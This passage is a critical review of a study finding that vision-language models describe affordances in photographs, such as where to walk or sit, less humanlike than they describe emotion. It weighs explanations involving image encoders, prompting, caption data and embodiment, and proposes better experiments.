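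The future tasks are the best evidence against this explanation, because they had the longest prompts and the most humanlike answers. The gap also appeared when models received the instructions written for people, which are only about 150 characters long for walking directions.

To measure uncertainty, the team counted the descriptions that contained any of 32 hedging words, such as "maybe" and "seems". Models hedged more than people overall. They hedged least on general knowledge and significantly more on affect, sensory and future tasks. Their hedging on affordances fell in between and did not differ significantly from any of the other four groups.

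These comparisons are imprecise. The odds of hedging were about eight times higher on affordances than on general knowledge, and even this difference was not significant. One reason may be that the analysis used log odds, which exaggerate differences between very small percentages. A model that never hedged had a value of about −11.5, and one that hedged in 1% of its answers had a value of −4.6. Still, hedging probably does not explain the gap, since models hedged most on future tasks and did best on them.

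Rosenberg and colleagues also write that the models' affordance descriptions come across as "confidently wrong", because the models hedged little on a task they did badly at. Their own test doesn't support this, as it found no reliable difference in hedging between affordances and the groups with the most.

The third explanation is that models know only which things usually occur together, and therefore give generic answers. The team counted scores below 0 as a sign of such answers. These scores were much rarer on affordance tasks than on affect or future tasks, so the team concluded that generic descriptions did not cause the gap.

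But a score below 0 identifies only answers close to what people typically wrote about that photograph. Suppose a model responded to all 40 photographs with "walk forward slowly and watch for obstacles". People would have mentioned the door, the aisle or the steps, so this answer would be far from the human centre and score well above 0. The test would therefore miss a very generic answer. Scores below 0 are also bound to be rarer in a group whose average is higher, so their low share on affordances is partly a result of the gap itself. A better test would compare how similar a model's answers are across photographs with how similar people's answers are across the same photographs.

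### Replacing the picture with a text

A model has to work out a three-dimensional layout from a flat picture to identify where someone can walk or sit. If the image encoder loses too much of the layout, the language model can't describe it, even with extensive knowledge of chairs. The team therefore gave models the layout in words instead.

One of the researchers, Michelle Greene, wrote a description of each scene that included distances and relative positions. For a photograph of a church, she mentioned chairs directly in front of the viewer and to the left, an altar about 25 metres away up two shallow steps, and seating on both sides of the altar. A typical volunteer had described only a large church with some wooden chairs and a pulpit further back. Six models, the newest from each family, received Greene's descriptions in place of the photographs, along with the instructions given to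 human participants for walking directions and sitting.

The models' average HCD rose from 0.16 with the photographs to 0.22 with the texts, so their answers became less humanlike. The increase came entirely from the sitting task, and the texts made no difference to walking directions.

The texts might have left out something important, so the team gave them to human participants who never saw the photographs. The participants' HCD averaged 0.11, and they did much better on sitting than on walking directions. The paper reports 800 participants, who each wrote between 1 and 40 descriptions. But ten descriptions for each of 40 photographs in each of two tasks also makes 800, so this may be the number of descriptions, written by fewer people.

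Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the texts contained enough information for people, that the models couldn't use it, and that the image encoder therefore does not explain the gap. The first two claims are reasonable for sitting but not for walking. The paper does not give the models' scores for the two tasks separately, so the table estimates them roughly from its regression coefficients. The ranges reflect two possible readings of those coefficients.

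| Task | Six models, photograph | Six models, text | People, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking directions | 0.12 to 0.19 | 0.12 to 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Sitting | 0.13 to 0.20 | 0.26 to 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

On walking directions, the models did about as well as people who had read the same text. The difference between models and people comes entirely from sitting, where the models did much worse with the text than with the picture, while people did almost equally well with either.

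The sitting result might come from the models following the instructions literally. The instructions ask for "any and all surfaces" where one might reasonably sit, and the texts mention seating explicitly. A model that took this literally could list every seat with its distance, while most people would pick one or two and give a reason. The paper doesn't compare what the models and people wrote, so it is unclear whether the models chose different seats, listed more of them or just repeated the measurements.

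The last step of the argument has a more general problem. If a weak encoder were the only cause of the gap, accurate texts should have helped, so the language model or the way it answers must also contribute. But the encoder could be weak too, since even then better spatial information wouldn't help a language model that handles affordances badly.

The six models were also a poor choice for explaining the gap, because they had little gap to explain. Their average gap with the photographs was less than half of what the first experiment implied for the affordance answers of all 18 models. Even if the texts had brought them level with people who read the same texts, they would have improved by only 0.05 on average. The test should have used models with a large gap, most of which it left out.

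### Independent evidence of weak vision

Other researchers have found that VLMs do badly on very simple visual tasks, so the image encoder probably plays some part in the affordance gap.

An early demonstration came from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024). At the time, most open VLMs used CLIP as their encoder. The researchers found pairs of pictures with similar embeddings in CLIP but different ones in DINOv2, another image network, and wrote questions about the visible differences. A model scored on a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures. All the models struggled, including GPT-4V. This test implicates the encoder more directly than most, because a language model can't describe a difference that the encoder has not passed on.

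Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, gave 51 vision tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. More than half of the tests came from batteries that clinicians and researchers use to examine patients, for example after a stroke. The models had to compare the lengths of lines, match unfamiliar blobs and name objects from their outlines. For comparison, the researchers used published results from healthy adults for 24 tests and recruited 60 people online for the other 27. Most of the 1,586 test items were not available online, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them.

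Clinicians call a deficit significant when a patient scores more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests for which the spread of human scores was known, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had deficits on 16. The models named ordinary objects as well as people did, or better. They also matched people at naming separate letters and simple shapes, but were much less accurate when these overlapped.

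The clinical threshold can make a small difference look serious. If nearly every healthy adult gets nearly every item right, the standard deviation is tiny, and a few mistakes are enough to count as a deficit, even though some tests had only five items. Most of the tests the models passed required naming something, while the tests they failed mostly required comparing or matching, so the pattern may partly reflect the type of question. Neither problem explains why the models got worse at naming when the shapes overlapped.

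These results don't show which part of the models is at fault. Tangtartharakul and Storrs mention a study of open models in which the encoder captured relationships such as relative length well enough, but the language model could not use them without further training. Similarly, in the tests on absent people and block towers, models had information that their answers did not reflect. For those cases, Rosenberg and colleagues may be right that the encoder is not the main problem.

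A weak encoder could also be a result of sparse captions. University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports Storrs's explanation that training captions name many objects but seldom describe the exact size, shape and position of lines. CLIP learned from captions, so its training did not reward preserving details that no caption mentions. If captions seldom mention how high a ledge is, training would do little to make the encoder represent its height.

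#### Newer models

The three models that Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested date from 2024. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on a different set of basic tasks in *BabyVision*. They wrote 388 questions modelled on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, with tasks such as following a line through a tangle or finding the piece that fits a gap. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all of them.

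| | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |
| Spatial perception | 94.7% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 12.8% |
| Choosing the right view of a 3D structure | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 19.8% |
| Counting stacked blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |

Counting stacked blocks is probably the closest of these tasks to judging affordances, because some blocks are hidden and the viewer has to infer a three-dimensional structure from a flat picture. No model got more than 20.5% right.

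The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the average three-year-old but about 20 points below the average six-year-old. Most of the other models scored below the three-year-olds. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven on ten kinds of basic visual task, and found that larger models were not consistently better.

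Chen and colleagues suggest that models fail because they have to turn shapes into words before reasoning about them. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview described four puzzle pieces in detail but missed the exact contour that mattered. However, the researchers also tested image generators, which could draw a route through a maze instead of describing it, and none solved a single maze. Having to use words is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem.

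Gemini, GPT and Claude ranked in the same order on these questions as in the comparison of descriptions, as one would expect if basic vision contributed to humanlike descriptions. This is very weak evidence, though, because three families would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, and the model versions differed.

Newer models have come out since January 2026, and the ones Luo and colleagues tested in October still often reported object parts that had been removed from the picture. Basic visual errors therefore remain, although that test measured a different skill.

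Weak vision may matter less for free descriptions than for other affordance tasks. A model with only a rough idea of the layout can still write directions that mention the door, the aisle and the counter and closely match what people write. Judging whether a wheelchair would fit between the shelves requires comparing two widths accurately, and models made this kind of judgement badly in the clinical tests. Models could therefore show a small affordance gap in descriptions even if their basic vision is very weak.

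### Telling the model where it stands

Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that models don't automatically imagine themselves inside the scene, so they added the viewer's position to the instructions. The new prompt for walking directions begins by telling the model that it is standing where the camera is, facing into the scene. The same six models answered the new prompts, again for walking and sitting.

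The team reports that the new prompt produced a statistically significant improvement of 0.007 (p = 0.04), about 4% of the affordance gap and far too little to explain it. It also reports that the prompt helped more with sitting than with walking, based on a prompt-by-task interaction of −0.14.

The signs of these two numbers are inconsistent with this account, because neither way of reading them shows an improvement on both tasks. The regression predicts HCD, where lower is better, and gives the difference between the two prompts as +0.007 and the interaction for sitting as −0.14. If the coefficients describe the original prompt relative to the amended one, the amended prompt improved walking directions by 0.007 but made sitting about 0.13 worse. If they describe the amended prompt relative to the original, it improved sitting by about 0.13 but made walking directions 0.007 worse.

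Other results in the paper are mixed. The text-for-image test had almost the same interaction, −0.13, and there the average scores confirm that the change made judgements of sitting worse. If the team set up both regressions in the same way, the viewpoint prompt made them worse too. However, the odds of a score above 1 were about 26% higher with the original prompt, which suggests that the viewpoint prompt prevented some of the worst answers. The main text gives no average HCD for the viewpoint prompt, but anyone could calculate it from the team's posted data, which would settle the question.

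The answer matters because this is the only change in the second experiment that is supposed to have helped, and Rosenberg and colleagues rely on it to conclude that models have trouble projecting themselves into a scene as a humanlike agent. If the prompt made the sitting answers worse, the experiment would provide almost no direct evidence for that conclusion.

Even a clear benefit would be hard to interpret, because the original instructions for sitting already told the model to imagine being in the scene and needing to rest, and the new prompt added only the camera's position. The researchers also suggest that telling a model the agent has a size helps, but the amended prompt printed in the paper doesn't mention size. A more informative test would describe agents with different bodies, such as a toddler, a tall adult and someone using a wheelchair, and check whether the model's suggestions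 changed as people's do.

### Affordance language in captions

The last explanation is that training captions may leave out affordances because people seldom mention what is obvious. Someone who captions a photograph of a park bench, for example, is unlikely to add that people can sit on it. A model's training data might therefore have many pictures of benches but little text about sitting.

Since the training data of most closed models are secret, the team examined two public collections of captions. Conceptual 12M (CC12M) contains 12 million pictures with text from the web, and RedCaps contains another 12 million from Reddit. For comparison they used WikiHow, whose how-to articles should describe many affordances.

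The team first counted words. They compiled 40 emotional terms and 150 affordance terms, such as "allow", "use", "narrow" and "path", then chose 40 of the affordance terms so that the two lists had similar frequencies in a general sample of English. Emotional terms made up 52% of the matches in CC12M, 56% in RedCaps and 36% in WikiHow. The figure would be about 50% if captions used both lists as often as ordinary English does, so affordance words are only slightly rarer in captions than emotional ones. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that this difference is too small to explain the gap.

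They then used a program that analyses grammar to check how the terms were used. The table shows how much more common each feature was in WikiHow than in the captions, in percentage points. Cramér's V, in brackets, measures the strength of the association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| Feature | WikiHow compared with CC12M | WikiHow compared with RedCaps |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence contains "you" or "your" | +90.4 (0.88) | +93.2 (0.93) |
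| The sentence is an instruction, such as "open the door" | +12.9 (0.18) | +1.1 (0.01) |
| The term is a verb | +11.7 (0.11) | −6.3 (0.06) |
| The term expresses a purpose, such as "for walking" | +5.8 (0.11) | +4.2 (0.08) |
| The term follows a word like "can" or "should" | +3.3 (0.11) | +2.8 (0.09) |
| The term comes with a spatial phrase, such as "through the door" | −3.5 (0.04) | −9.1 (0.10) |

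All the differences were statistically significant, but the published statistics imply that each comparison included more than a million occurrences, enough to make even a trivial difference significant. Only the difference in "you" and "your" was large. Captions contained more spatial phrases than the how-to articles, which suggests that captions describe layouts without relating them to anyone who might act there.

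Rosenberg and colleagues infer that if sparse training data contribute to the gap, the data probably lack language that addresses an agent. But how-to articles use "you" because they give advice. An article about writing a cover letter addresses its reader throughout and contains nothing about where one could walk or sit. Captions describe pictures and rarely address anybody. The comparison between how-to articles and captions therefore mostly measures a difference in genre, and would probably have given much the same result for any subject.

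The difference is also suspiciously large. A gap of 93.2 points is possible only if at least 93.2% of the WikiHow sentences contained "you" or "your", which is remarkably high even for advice. The program may have treated longer passages of WikiHow as single sentences. Longer passages are more likely to contain "you", so the difference would then partly reflect length.

The team's own results on emotion raise a bigger objection. The grammatical analysis covered sentences with emotional terms as well as affordance terms, so it doesn't show that "you" is missing from affordance language in particular. If captions seldom contain "you could sit here", they presumably seldom contain "you would feel calm here" either. Yet with a good prompt, the models' descriptions of what a person would feel were close to people's. A shortage of "you" in captions therefore can't by itself explain why models do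 worse on affordances than on emotion.

VLMs also learn from far more than captions. Their language models train on huge amounts of ordinary text, which probably includes many how-to articles. They may lack such language paired with pictures, from which a model could learn which ledge in a photograph is low enough to sit on. The caption analysis doesn't distinguish a shortage of this language overall from a shortage of it paired with pictures.

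The team did not change any model's training data, so the link between captions and the affordance gap remains a correlation. They propose adding language that addresses an agent to a model's training. A researcher could take an open model with a large gap and train one copy on captions rewritten to say what a viewer could do, such as "you could rest on the low wall by the fountain". A second copy would train on captions of the same length that address the viewer but describe colours or objects. If only the first copy's affordance answers became more humanlike, the original training would have lacked information about actions. If both copies improved equally, the model would have needed only practice in addressing someone.

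## What the mismatches say about the models' understanding

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from the affordance gap that pictures and text are not enough to learn what people can do in a place. The same results could mean that pictures and text contain this information but current models have not learned to use it, or that it is missing only because people rarely write it down. The gap may also be weak evidence about the models' understanding, since a model's answer can differ from people's and still be right.

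Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, trace the dispute, which is older than VLMs, to Stevan Harnad. He compared a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols to someone learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The learner could work out which words belong together, but not what any of them refers to. Piantadosi and Hill argue instead that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, so a model can learn important parts of it from text. A VLM has an advantage over Harnad's learner because its words come with pictures, but it can't try out a ledge to see if it is comfortable.

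### Pictures and text may be enough

If people who lack a sense know the same things as everyone else, that sense can't be the only source of the knowledge. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), neuroscientists at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind understand colour much as sighted people do. For example, they know that two bananas are probably the same colour, and why.

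Blind people might have learned this by linking colours to their other senses, like the blind man John Locke described who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* discusses this possibility and describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people judged how similar colour words were. The similarities showed up in the visual cortex in sighted people, but in language-related regions in blind people. Language therefore seems to be the main source of blind people's knowledge of colour.

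Language models are a more extreme test, since they have no senses. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were. The models received written specifications, such as a numerical code for each colour, along with three human ratings as examples. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.89 for colour, but less strongly for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and the sound of musical instruments (0.42). The result for consonants is better than it looks, because the ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated at only 0.46. The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do.

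Marjieh and colleagues describe these results as a lower bound on how much language reveals about perception. If a model succeeds, the information must have been in its training data, but a model can also fail to extract information that was there.

However, judging colours from their codes is very different from judging where to sit in a photograph. The correlations were highest for the three qualities that a number can specify, and the prompt included that number. A photograph of a shop doesn't give the height of the ledge or the width of the aisle, so a model has to work them out before it can use anything it has read about sitting and walking. Textbooks also explain octaves and colour wheels, but they don't describe the best place to rest in a particular thrift store.

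The evidence from blindness has a similar weakness, because blind people have bodies and use them to sit, climb and squeeze through gaps. Their knowledge of colour shows only that language can make up for one missing sense in someone who has several others. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports evidence that touch partly compensates for sight. It also describes a comparison in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Language may convey rough differences in size but leave out the finer ones that often determine whether a person fits through a gap.

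The claim that pictures and text are enough would be doubtful if models kept improving at everything else as they grew but their affordance answers stayed just as far from people's. The trends over release dates are too imprecise to show this.

### People leave the obvious unsaid

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which he called the maxim of quantity. People don't usually mention that a man has two legs, because the listener assumes it. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call the resulting mismatch between text and the world reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed" and seven times as often as "blinked". People wrote "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time".

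Gordon and Van Durme point out that some facts hardly ever appear in text, such as that people can't walk through walls or grab something out of reach. They suggest that such knowledge is either innate or comes from physical interaction before a child learns to speak. These examples concern affordances, so reporting bias should be unusually strong for the questions on which models do worst. It would also explain why models struggle with the tasks that people find easiest.

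Facts that go unsaid may still be learnable from text. As Gordon and Van Durme point out, obvious facts leave traces in sentences about something else. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, "we ate standing up because every chair was taken" implies that people usually sit on chairs to eat. A program that counts explicit statements, like those of 2013, would miss most of this. A language model learns from every word of such sentences, and a VLM also learns from photographs, which show people sitting on benches even when the caption doesn't mention it.

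If reporting bias causes the gap, text that spells out the missing knowledge should close it. Nobody has reported this test for scenes, but Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) did something similar with single words in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They trained GPT-4o-mini to predict ratings of how strongly people experience each word through six senses and five parts of the body. They then took other words and measured how similar the words' ratings were to one another, both in the model and in people. Training raised the correlation between the two sets of similarities from 0.19 to 0.72.

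A version trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved on the English ratings for parts of the body, from 0.11 to 0.35. A version that learned about the senses from questions and answers reached only 0.14, so the format of the training mattered as much as its subject.

The training improved the model's ratings without giving it a body, so written information can apparently replace some of what a body provides. However, the people who supplied the ratings did have bodies, and the model may have learned mainly how to use the scale. Before training, its ratings of how strongly people experience words by sight correlated at −0.08 with human ratings. A model that can describe photographs surely has the information that "table" names something visible and "justice" doesn't, so at least part of the original deficit was probably a failure to use that information in its ratings.

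If reporting bias explains the mismatches, models should do relatively well on scenes where the usual action is impossible, because people do write about exceptions such as a wet bench, a locked gate or a chair with a broken leg. Researchers could also test this without training any models. If models did worst on these scenes, reporting bias would be a poor explanation.

### Some knowledge may need a moving body

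James Gibson held that people perceive affordances directly, from patterns that stay constant as they move. For example, on flat ground the horizon crosses objects at the walker's eye height, however close the walker comes, so a wall well below the horizon is low relative to the walker's body. The horizon in a photograph instead marks the height of the camera, which may not match the viewer's eye height. Rosenberg and colleagues take from Gibson the idea that no flat picture can fully replace moving through a place.

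The best evidence from models for this view comes from word ratings. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. Some scales, such as how pleasant, arousing or concrete a word was, did not directly concern the senses or movement. Others measured how much people experience a thing through each sense, or through actions with parts of the body such as the hands, feet or torso. The table shows the number of scales on which each model's ratings resembled a person's about as closely as two people's ratings resembled each other.

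| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither senses nor movement (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human benchmark came from 22,730 pairs of people for the scales in the first row, but only 105 for the senses and 196 for movement. Small samples make differences harder to detect, which should have helped the models on the last two rows, so the decline is probably real. It also matches the results for scenes, where models came close to people on emotion and did worst on what a person could do there.

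The cause is less clear from the table. Only GPT-4 succeeded on the senses and movement, and it was no more embodied than the other models. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also found that larger models' sensory ratings were closer to people's. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may be weak on movement either because people seldom describe movements in text (reporting bias) or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

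Xu and colleagues also tested whether training on pictures helps. GPT-4, which was trained on pictures as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales related to vision, and how closely a scale related to vision explained 70% of the variation in the gains. In the comparison between Gemini and the text-only PaLM, it explained 26%. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Marjieh and colleagues found that its advantage over the other models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, say Xu and colleagues' results fit a compromise that many theories of memory already accept, that language and bodily experience both contribute to concepts.

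Evidence also comes from people, such as the infants and newly sighted children who learned about objects by moving. Rosenberg and colleagues add that real objects produce very different brain responses from pictures of them. These findings make it plausible that a body helps, but a system with far more data might reach the same knowledge without one. The benefit might also come from the changing view rather than the movement that causes it, in which case video could provide the same benefit.

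The embodiment explanation also fits poorly with how well models did on the senses. With the custom prompt, their descriptions of sounds, smells and temperature were nearly as close to people's as their descriptions of objects, yet a system without a nose or skin ought to struggle with these too. Defenders could reply that affordances require knowledge of action as well as sensation, and that Xu and colleagues found the lowest agreement on action.

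Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) argue in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* that VLMs can't examine a picture step by step as people do. This could explain some of the models' errors more simply than their lack of a body does. The study gave people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, tasks such as counting overlapping shapes and finding the odd one out among six drawings. The longer people needed to find the odd one out for a geometric concept, the less accurate the models were (a correlation of −0.73 across 37 concepts). Difficulty with step-by-step viewing could explain why models give bad directions through a cluttered shop. It less naturally explains their errors in judging whether one can move through a place, because people make that judgement in a fraction of a second.

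#### Would action data help?

If knowledge of affordances depends on acting, training on records of action should improve it. Rosenberg and colleagues cite 2026 work by Zhang and colleagues in which exploring an environment seemed to help VLMs learn. But letting VLMs interact with block towers did not make them reliable on new tasks.

Experiments with robots give reason not to expect too much from action data alone. Xie and Alanwar tested systems that turn pictures and instructions into movements. One completed the task it was told to do in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task. When the layout of the scene also identified a task, the system ignored the instruction and never completed the one it was told to do. A second system followed a changed instruction in 28% of the same trials and completed neither task in 42%. Both systems had learned from actions, but the first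 ignored information that its training had made redundant. Similarly, practising only on chairs of one height would not teach a robot that height matters.

The best evidence against the view that understanding affordances requires embodiment would be a model trained without action data that adjusted its answers to different bodies as people do. For example, given an unfamiliar photograph, it might suggest different seats for a toddler and a wheelchair user.

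### A different answer can still be right

HCD penalises a model for mentioning something useful that most people leave out, such as two shallow steps on the way through a church. It can also reward an answer that resembles people's only in its phrasing. The instructions for the sitting task include a sample answer that picks a couch "because it looks cozy". People and models both read this sentence and may have copied it, which would make their answers more similar.

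Instruction training can also hide what a model has learned. When Xu and colleagues asked how much a word evoked an experience of sensing or moving, GPT models replied that they had no biological body and so could not have such experiences. The researchers had to ask how much "human beings" experience it instead. A model trained this way might have learned where a tired person would sit and still give an assistant's cautious, exhaustive answer.

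The way researchers ask seems to matter in other experiments too. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a large and consistent gap between the properties 21 models listed for abstract concepts and those people listed. It also cites studies in which language models could approximate people's ratings of words on emotional and sensory scales. In two Gemma 3 models, the researchers found some evidence of internal features related to movement and the senses, bodily states and social life. A model's free descriptions may therefore leave out information that it has, as happened with the people who were missing from pictures. Rosenberg and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether models represent affordances they do not express.

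If likeness to people is a poor sign of understanding, as this objection implies, the models' good scores on emotion and future events are also weak evidence of it. Anyone who raises the objection also has to explain why the gap is largest for affordances. Borrowed phrasing and the habits of an assistant should affect every task, and the questions about emotion also ask the model to imagine being in the scene. A better prompt solved that problem for emotion but not for affordances. Models also did worse than people on most affordance tests with agreed answers, where sounding human doesn't raise the score.

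*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) suggests that researchers look for measurable differences between what systems with and without bodily experience represent, since the lack of a body does not by itself rule out a language model as a model of the mind. If there are no such differences, there is little reason to say that bodily experience matters.

For affordances, the most useful thing to measure would be whether the answers work. Researchers could ask blindfolded volunteers to follow directions written by people and by models, with someone beside them for safety, and count the wrong turns and collisions. If the models' directions failed no more often than people's, the gap between the descriptions would be a difference in style, but a much higher failure rate would be a sign of a more substantive difference.

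### From 18 models to all pictures and text

Rosenberg and colleagues found that their 18 models' descriptions were less human-like for affordances than for other things. The claim that pictures and text cannot suffice is much stronger, because it covers models that nobody has built. As with Marjieh and colleagues' lower bound, a better model might learn more from the same data. Rosenberg and colleagues' conclusion is more cautious than their abstract, and leaves open whether simulation, robotics or some other method could close the gap.

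The paper also states that the gap "does not improve with model scale", but the team tested release dates, not size. The models varied enormously in size. The DeepSeek models were by far the furthest from people, and both were small versions, one with about a billion parameters. Larger models also did better on ratings of the senses, so size might well matter for scenes.

The gap is hard to attribute to the body mainly because people differ from VLMs in many other ways. They learn from far less text, keep learning all their lives and have other people to correct them. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap. Isolating the body's contribution requires comparing models that are otherwise equal, and neither the scene descriptions nor the word ratings provide such a comparison. The block-tower experiment comes closer, but it was about stability, not what a person could do in a place.

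A fairer test would train three copies of one open VLM on different data. The first would train on first-person video with a record of the movements that produced each view, the second on the same video without the movements, and the third on an equal amount of text describing what a viewer could do in pictured places. The table shows what each account predicts for new photographs.

| Account | Video with movements | Video alone | Written actions |
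|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures and text are enough | No better than video alone | Some improvement | Some improvement |
| People leave the obvious unsaid | Little improvement | Little improvement | Most improvement |
| Knowledge of action needs a body | Most improvement | Little improvement | Little improvement |

Even if movements clearly added nothing, a follower of Gibson could object that the model had only watched someone else's movements and never chosen its own. A fourth copy that controlled a robot or a simulated body would answer this objection, but it would also see different things from the others. The researchers would have to replay its video to another copy that could not act, so that both saw the same things but only one had chosen its movements.
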